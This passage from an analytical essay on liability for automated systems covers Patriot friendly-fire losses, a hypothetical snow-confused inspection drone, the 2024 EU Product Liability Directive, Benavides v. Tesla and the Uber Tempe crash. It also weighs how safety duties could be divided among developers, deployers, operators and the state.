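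On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. American investigators concluded that the Patriot units had mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Between the two losses, an American F-16 had fired at a Patriot radar that was tracking it, but no one was hurt.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own inquiry in 2005. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The system's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. Even if the computer misclassified an aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 20,000, it would have made about two such errors. The inquiry also found that the electronic identification system had performed poorly,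 as it had in earlier exercises. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

The current directive would require testing in realistic conditions, and a sky full of friendly aircraft is realistic, but its language on testing focuses on adversaries. The explicit requirement to account for "risks to non-targets" is part of the senior review, from which a crewed battery defending troops or a base against missiles would probably be exempt. If the crew approves each launch, the weapon may instead be exempt as semi-autonomous. Deveraux also treats missile defence as a separate case, so his checklist might not have applied to these crews either.

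The duty to monitor does cover exempt weapons, and it fits the identification problem well, since exercises had revealed that problem before the war. The duty would have helped less between the two losses. The services and the testing director could hardly have organised new tests in ten days. They could have warned the batteries or changed the conditions for firing, but the directive sets no deadline for doing so.

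A senior commander could have done more than the crew. He knew that the sky would be full of coalition aircraft, and he could have required batteries to consult headquarters before they fired, at least where the missile threat was low. A battery with working communications might have done so within a minute, at some risk to itself if the missile was real. Narrowing the computer's criteria to the missiles that Iraq was likely to have would have involved less delay and risk. The December 2025 text recommends that kind of restriction on target types, but somebody has to set it before the battery is in action.

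The crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have satisfied a duty of "appropriate care". Their screen showed a missile, their request for identification went unanswered, and their instructors had taught them to trust the machine. They could have looked more carefully for signs of a false alarm, but they had about a minute and no training in how to do it.

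## Who is liable after a mismatch and who should hold the duty

When a mismatch causes harm, a court may not hold liable the person required by regulation to check the conditions. The owner of the greenhouse could sue the manufacturer, the grid company and the employee who launched the drone, but would have to prove something different against each.

### The grounds for a claim

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three routes to compensation: fault, strict liability and product liability.

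In a negligence claim, the owner has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage. The employee could answer that, according to the manual, the drone could do inspections all year. The grid company has a weaker defense if it never asked how the manufacturer had tested the drone in winter. An employer normally also has to pay for its employees' negligence at work, so the owner would probably sue the company whether the fault was its own or the employee's.

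Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. The law imposes it on people who use something dangerous for their own purposes. German aviation law, for example, makes the keeper of an aircraft, including a drone, pay for damage it causes on the ground. Under such a rule, the grid company pays for the greenhouse even if nobody at the company could have known about the summer footage.

Product liability requires a defect in the product. Florida's courts use two tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably dangerous without it. For the drone, a lock that blocks take-off in winter would be an obvious alternative. A product can also be defective because its maker failed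 to warn of a danger, but the owner usually has to show that a warning would have changed what happened. If the grid company never opened the manual, a better warning in it would not have prevented the damage to the roof.

Suppose the manual had said "April to October only" and the company had flown in January anyway. The manufacturer could still be liable if it should have foreseen this misuse. Power lines need inspecting in winter, so a court might well ask why the manufacturer relied on a sentence in the manual.

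Several parties can share the fault. If the damage is €50,000 and a court holds the manufacturer 60% responsible and the grid company 40%, some legal systems let the owner collect only €30,000 from the manufacturer and €20,000 from the grid company. Others let the owner collect the full amount from either company, and leave the two to divide the cost between themselves. If the manufacturer is bankrupt and pays nothing, the owner can collect only €20,000 under the first rule but the full €50,000 under the second.

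### Proving that the mismatch caused the harm

Showing that the drone was over snow and that its training footage contained none does not prove that the mismatch caused it to choose that roof, because it might have chosen the same one if there had been no snow.

Suppose the system picks a bad place in 2% of emergency landings over bare ground and in 8% over snow. Out of 100 emergency landings over snow, eight go wrong, and about two of those would have gone wrong without the snow. The chance that snow caused any one of the eight is therefore about 75%, assuming that snow never prevents a bad landing. This would satisfy a court that asks whether the claim is more likely true than not. If the rate over snow were 3%, the chance would be about 33% and the owner would lose, even though snow had raised the risk by half.

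The owner has neither figure, and the manufacturer may never have measured the one for snow. An engineer with the flight logs could edit the snow out of the recorded images and rerun the same software. If it now rejects the roof, the snow probably made the difference, though an edited image is artificial and may cause errors of its own. Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that an expert could struggle to prove a defect or fault even if the defendant hands over its documentation, training data and logs, because nobody can easily trace how a learned system got from an input to an output.

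The owner must also show that something the defendant did wrong caused the damage. If the employee skipped the weather assessment that American rules require, she broke a duty. But she would have learned from it only that there was snow, which she could already see, and she might reasonably have launched anyway. In that case, skipping the assessment did not cause the damage.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

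The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes some of this easier to prove. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and a directive from 1985 continues to cover older ones. (The published text originally said "after 9 December", and the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought the start forward by a day.)

Under the new rules, software is a product and its developer is a manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable, even if it was not at fault, when the product lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the warning "April to October only" might not protect the drone's manufacturer. The manufacturer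 also remains liable for defects that arise after the sale from software under its control, including updates.

An owner with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as a breakdown of the training footage by month, and the manufacturer may have to compile it. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the drone was defective. If the case is so complex that the owner still faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, the court must presume it once the owner shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. In countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability, the second presumption could decide a claim that was 75% likely to be right, but it would probably not help an owner whose chance was one in three.

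The manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The manufacturer's own ignorance is not enough. This defence looks weak for the drone, because engineers have known for years that vision software can fail on unfamiliar scenes. Member states may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product.

The Directive has two gaps that affect the greenhouse. First, only natural persons can claim compensation under it, and not for property they use exclusively for professional purposes, so a commercial tomato grower could not claim, though someone who grows orchids as a hobby could. Second, it applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, which do not include the grid company unless it substantially modifies the drone. Claims against the company depend on national law. In 2022 the European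 Commission proposed a companion directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

If the drone was defective, the manufacturer would have to compensate the teacher in full, even if the employee was careless. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of the money from the grid company under national law.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home from work in Boca Raton, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. He had reached Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane county road that ends in a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Tesla's manual specified a different kind of highway for Autopilot, but according to the legal study site Quimbee, a driver could switch the system on anywhere with lane markings.

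McGee was on the phone with American Airlines, trying to book a flight, when he dropped the phone and bent down to look for it. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he was doing about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone. The car went through the junction and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

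Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had 23 Autopilot "strikeouts" in the three months he owned the car, including one on that trip. In a strikeout, Autopilot switched itself off because the driver had ignored its warnings to pay attention. The driver could get it back by putting the car into park and then into drive.

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, as Fortune (2025) reports, but let a jury hear the claims about design and warnings. The plaintiffs told the jury that the car should have had a geofence to keep Autopilot off roads like this one, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for obstacles outside its lane.

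On 1 August 2025, the jury held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), the law firm Hanson Bridgett's summary of the court documents, the jury set compensation at $59 million for Benavides's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed 33% of that, about $42.6 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages.

McGee's larger share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed but did not free it from liability. It might have if McGee himself had sued. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that in most states, a driver with 67% of the fault would have collected nothing. Most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were the drivers. Under the new EU Directive, a driver's fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes to bystanders,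 so a manufacturer in Tesla's position would owe the two bystanders full compensation. However, European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict. It argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that geofencing was not industry custom, and that McGee alone had caused the crash by accelerating through a stop sign without looking. It also said he had neither read nor followed its warnings.

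Tesla's point about custom is only partly convincing. General Motors was already selling its restricted system, so a geofence was clearly feasible, even if most manufacturers didn't use one. The argument about causation is harder to dismiss. A geofence would have forced McGee to steer on Card Sound Road, and people who have to steer can't look at the floor for long. But he already had one hand on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator, and careless drivers were reaching for their phones before Autopilot existed. The verdict doesn't seem to show which of the three missing features persuaded the jury, so it is weaker evidence for a legal duty to enforce an operational design domain than some headlines suggested.

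Judge Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026. She wrote that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Four months earlier she had sanctioned Tesla for wilful violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports both decisions.

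Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked it to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes, which would be about $128 million. Tesla also relies on a 2025 Florida appeals court decision that ruled out punitive damages in the lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash. The appeal appears to have been undecided in early December. Tesla has meanwhile settled several other cases over fatal crashes, according to Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026).

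### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk.

The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other". It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path.

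The software detected that the car was about to hit her 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. The car hit her at 39 mph. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, so that the two systems would not interfere with each other.

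Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The NTSB found that a television programme was streaming on her phone and that she kept looking down. She looked up about a second before the impact. Her lawyers maintained that she was only listening to the programme. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it removed the second. It could review video of its drivers but rarely did.

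The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms.

In March 2019, a county prosecutor announced that she saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber as a company, and gave little explanation. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

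A check before the trip would have found nothing wrong, since the road was dry and Uber had chosen it for testing. People cross roads away from crosswalks in every city, and the designers could have learned this without visiting the road. Vasquez could not have learned by looking at the street that the designers had left such crossings out. She could have seen Herzberg, though, and her job was to watch for what the software missed.

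The outcomes in Florida and Arizona are not directly comparable because a civil jury can divide responsibility by percentages, whereas a prosecutor must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. That is hard to do against a company when different employees wrote the software, set the one-second delay and cut the second operator. Still, in Tempe only the person in the car ended up with a criminal record.

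### Too much blame, or too little

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the human closest to an automated system often absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. Her examples include Air France 447, after which public attention centred on the pilots. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) describes the earlier case of Kenji Urada, who died in 1981 while repairing an industrial robot that was still switched on. He was blamed for violating the safety protocol.

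Elish's complaint is about people who get more blame than their control over events justifies, which still allows that the nearest person is sometimes the one who behaved worst. McGee had a lot of control. He had a brake pedal and a long history of warnings, and it would be odd to call him a scapegoat. Vasquez had some control, but no say over the software, the delay or the empty seat beside her.

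The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried in 2004 about the opposite problem, a "responsibility gap" in which nobody can fairly be blamed. His argument is roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they could know what it would do and had enough control over it.
2. A machine that goes on learning follows rules that nobody wrote and nobody can fully predict.
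3. So for some of the harm it does, it is unfair to blame either its maker or its operator.
4. Society must therefore give up such machines or accept that some harm has no responsible person.

Critics mostly attack the third step. They argue that even if the manufacturer can't predict a particular landing, it knows it is selling a machine it can't fully predict, and it can be blamed for doing so without precautions. Similarly, a dog owner can be blamed for a bite even if nobody could have predicted which child the dog would bite. Others reply that compensation doesn't require blame. An expert group set up by the European Commission, whose work Fernández Llorca and colleagues summarise, concluded that harm from AI can and should be attributed to existing people or organisations, so machines don't need to be treated as legal persons.

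Strict liability covers the greenhouse repairs but leaves part of the responsibility gap open, because a bereaved family may want to know who did wrong, and criminal law usually requires fault. Still, for systems like the drone, which stopped learning before it left the factory, the gap seems much narrower than Matthias feared. Anyone with access to the drone's training footage could have checked how many pictures showed snow. In the Florida and Arizona cases, several people had made avoidable mistakes, and the difficulty was dividing the blame among them.

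### Who is best placed to hold the duty

Lawyers and economists often ask which party could have avoided an accident most cheaply, an approach associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. The answer depends on what each party knows and controls, what its precautions cost, and whether it has a reason to take them.

**The operator** sees the local conditions and can often stop the system at once. She may also be in danger, which gives her a strong incentive to be careful. But she usually knows little about how the system was tested, monitors badly over long periods, and can't redesign anything. Fining the grid company's employee would not make the manufacturer look through its footage, and it might make operators hide near misses that the manufacturer needs to hear about.

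**The deployer** decides where and how often to use the system, trains the staff, and makes money from it. It also sees the results of many missions. A large grid company can refuse to buy a drone without a winter test report, but a farmer with one drone lacks that bargaining power. An insurer that covers thousands of farmers might demand the report for them.

**The developer** knows the training data and the tests, and can protect every customer with one change to the software, but it can't know about temporary local events such as a village fair. Business groups also warn that a heavy duty on developers would backfire. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in the appeal of the Tesla verdict, argues that a manufacturer who adds one safety feature should not be liable for leaving out others. It adds that such liability would keep life-saving technology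 off the market, and that extra features can create new dangers. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind.

That trade-off is real for automatic braking. It's much less clear for a geofence, which only returns the driver to ordinary driving, unless Autopilot also makes driving safer on the roads where the geofence would block it. A developer who pays for none of the damage has little reason to spend money on limits, especially ones that make the product less attractive. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how many crashes the technology prevents on roads it wasn't designed for, and there isn't enough public data to establish them.

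**The state** can set the same minimum standard for every company and collect reports from all of them, so it may notice a pattern that no single deployer would. But it is slow, often has few engineers, and seldom pays when its approval was wrong.

When the system is a weapon, the state deploys it and often specifies its design. In 1988, the US Supreme Court set out a defence that military suppliers can use against lawsuits over design. It applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose weaknesses they know about, but also a reason not to look for new ones.

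#### Chain-of-responsibility laws

Legislators can give the same duty to several parties at once. Under the Heavy Vehicle National Law, which applies in most of Australia, everyone who influences a lorry's journey has a safety duty, including the driver's employer, the scheduler, the loader and the company that sends the goods. Each must do what is reasonably practicable, which depends partly on how much control they have, and none can transfer the duty by contract. The law also forbids customers to demand a delivery time if they should know that the driver would have to speed to meet it.

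In the drone case, a law like this would cover the planner who scheduled an inspection for every week of the year and the manager who penalised cancelled flights. They may never have seen the drone, but they affected whether the employee felt able to cancel a flight.

Overlapping duties can lead each party to assume that another has done the check. They also produce a lot of paperwork, because every company wants proof that it did its part. Supporters of overlapping duties reply that giving the duty to one party is worse, because everyone else can then ignore the danger. The Australian approach reduces some of the confusion by linking each party's duty to how much control it has, but the "reasonably practicable" standard still leaves people unsure what to do on a given day. Drafters can reduce this uncertainty by giving each party specific tasks.

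### A worked example with two precautions

Suppose the expected loss from mismatches is 100 per mission (in any currency). The developer can build in an automatic limit that costs 5 per mission and prevents 80% of the loss. The operator can run a check that costs 20, mostly in working time, and prevents 30% of the remaining loss.

| Precautions | Their cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
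| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Operator's check only | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Automatic limit only | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Both | 25 | 14 | 39 |

By itself, the check costs 20 and prevents a loss of 30, so it is worth making. Once the limit is in place, only 20 of the loss remains and the check prevents just 6 of it, so adding the check raises the total cost from 25 to 39. Even a perfect check would only break even, because it would cost 20 to prevent a loss of 20.

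In 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose, the American judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. By this test, an operator who skips the check is negligent only if the drone has no limit. Her duty depends on what the developer has already done, so she needs to know whether the limit exists and works.

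If the law makes only the operator check, the total is 90, and the developer has no legal reason to spend 5 on a limit that would bring it down to 25. A grid company that bears the losses should be willing to pay up to 70 for that limit if it knows what the limit prevents, but it could learn that only from the developer's tests. The market also works badly if the losses fall on people who bought nothing, such as Naibel Benavides Leon.

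Local knowledge can make the check worthwhile again. The remaining loss of 20 is an average. Suppose that one mission in 20 takes place on a day with an unusual local danger that the limit can't detect, such as a fair under the power line. On those days the remaining loss is 210, and on the others it is 10. (The average is still 20, because 210 plus 19 times 10 is 400, and 400 divided by 20 missions is 20.)

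A check costs 20 and prevents 63 in expected harm on a fair day (30% of 210), but only 3 on an ordinary day. The company should therefore check on fair days only. With one fair day in 20 missions, this saves a net 43, or 2.15 per mission. Someone has to find out which days are fair days, but if that takes a call to the village before each mission, at a cost of 1 per call, the net saving is still 1.15 per mission, and the total cost per mission falls from 25 to 23.85.

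The check might also do better than 30% on those days, since a person who knows about the fair can postpone the flight. It might do worse on ordinary days if operators become less careful because they trust the limit. A company would have to estimate these figures from its own records, and the answer could go either way.

### A draft of a divided duty

The following draft gives each task to the party that can probably do it best. No legislature has adopted it, and a real law would need definitions and penalties.

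1. **Stating the limits.** The developer states the conditions in which it trained and tested the system, in terms an operator can check, and names any conditions a buyer would expect that it has not tested. It may not advertise the system for conditions outside this statement.
2. **Enforcing the limits.** If the system can measure a limit reliably and at reasonable cost, the developer makes it refuse to start outside that limit and gives it a safe fallback during use. The deployer may tighten a limit but not loosen it alone.
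3. **Checking local facts.** The deployer finds out about events, damage and other local conditions that the system can't measure, and passes them on. The operator confirms what she can see or has been told, in the time the deployer gives her for it.
4. **Refusing use.** The operator may refuse or stop a mission without penalty. The deployer suspends similar missions when it learns of a mismatch and tells the developer, which warns all other deployers. The regulator may suspend use everywhere.
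5. **Outside review.** If one organisation is both developer and deployer, somebody independent reviews its statement of limits before it uses the system near the public.
6. **Compensation.** An injured bystander can claim in full from the developer or the deployer if either broke its duty. Neither can pass its duty to the operator by contract.

For the drone, the first rule would have required the manufacturer to write "not tested over snow" instead of promising year-round inspections. The second would have required a lock only if the drone could measure the condition reliably. A camera might not recognise snow, but a lock connected to a thermometer could at least block flights on very cold days. The employee's duty would have been to look for snow and report it, which she could have done in a minute.

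On Card Sound Road, the second rule would have required Tesla to keep Autopilot off, since the car could have identified the road. The third rule fits that case less well. McGee was driving privately rather than for an employer, so he would have been his own deployer. A law for consumer products would need to require much less of people like him and more of the developer.

The fifth rule is for companies like Uber in 2018. An outside reviewer with a list of everything the software could recognise might have asked how it handled a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but might also have missed the problem, as Uber's own engineers did.

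Developers could try to escape liability by stating absurdly narrow limits, such as dry weather on straight roads below 20 mph. The advertising rule discourages this, because few people would buy such a car. The rule works less well if the buyer has no alternative supplier or the real sales pitch happens in private.

Emergencies are harder to provide for. An ambulance service may need to fly a drone with a defibrillator through heavier rain than anyone has tested, and a military commander may have only bad options. The draft could allow the deployer to override a limit if it records the reason and tells the operator which limit it has lifted. Whoever orders the override should answer for that decision. The developer would remain liable for defects unrelated to the lifted limit.
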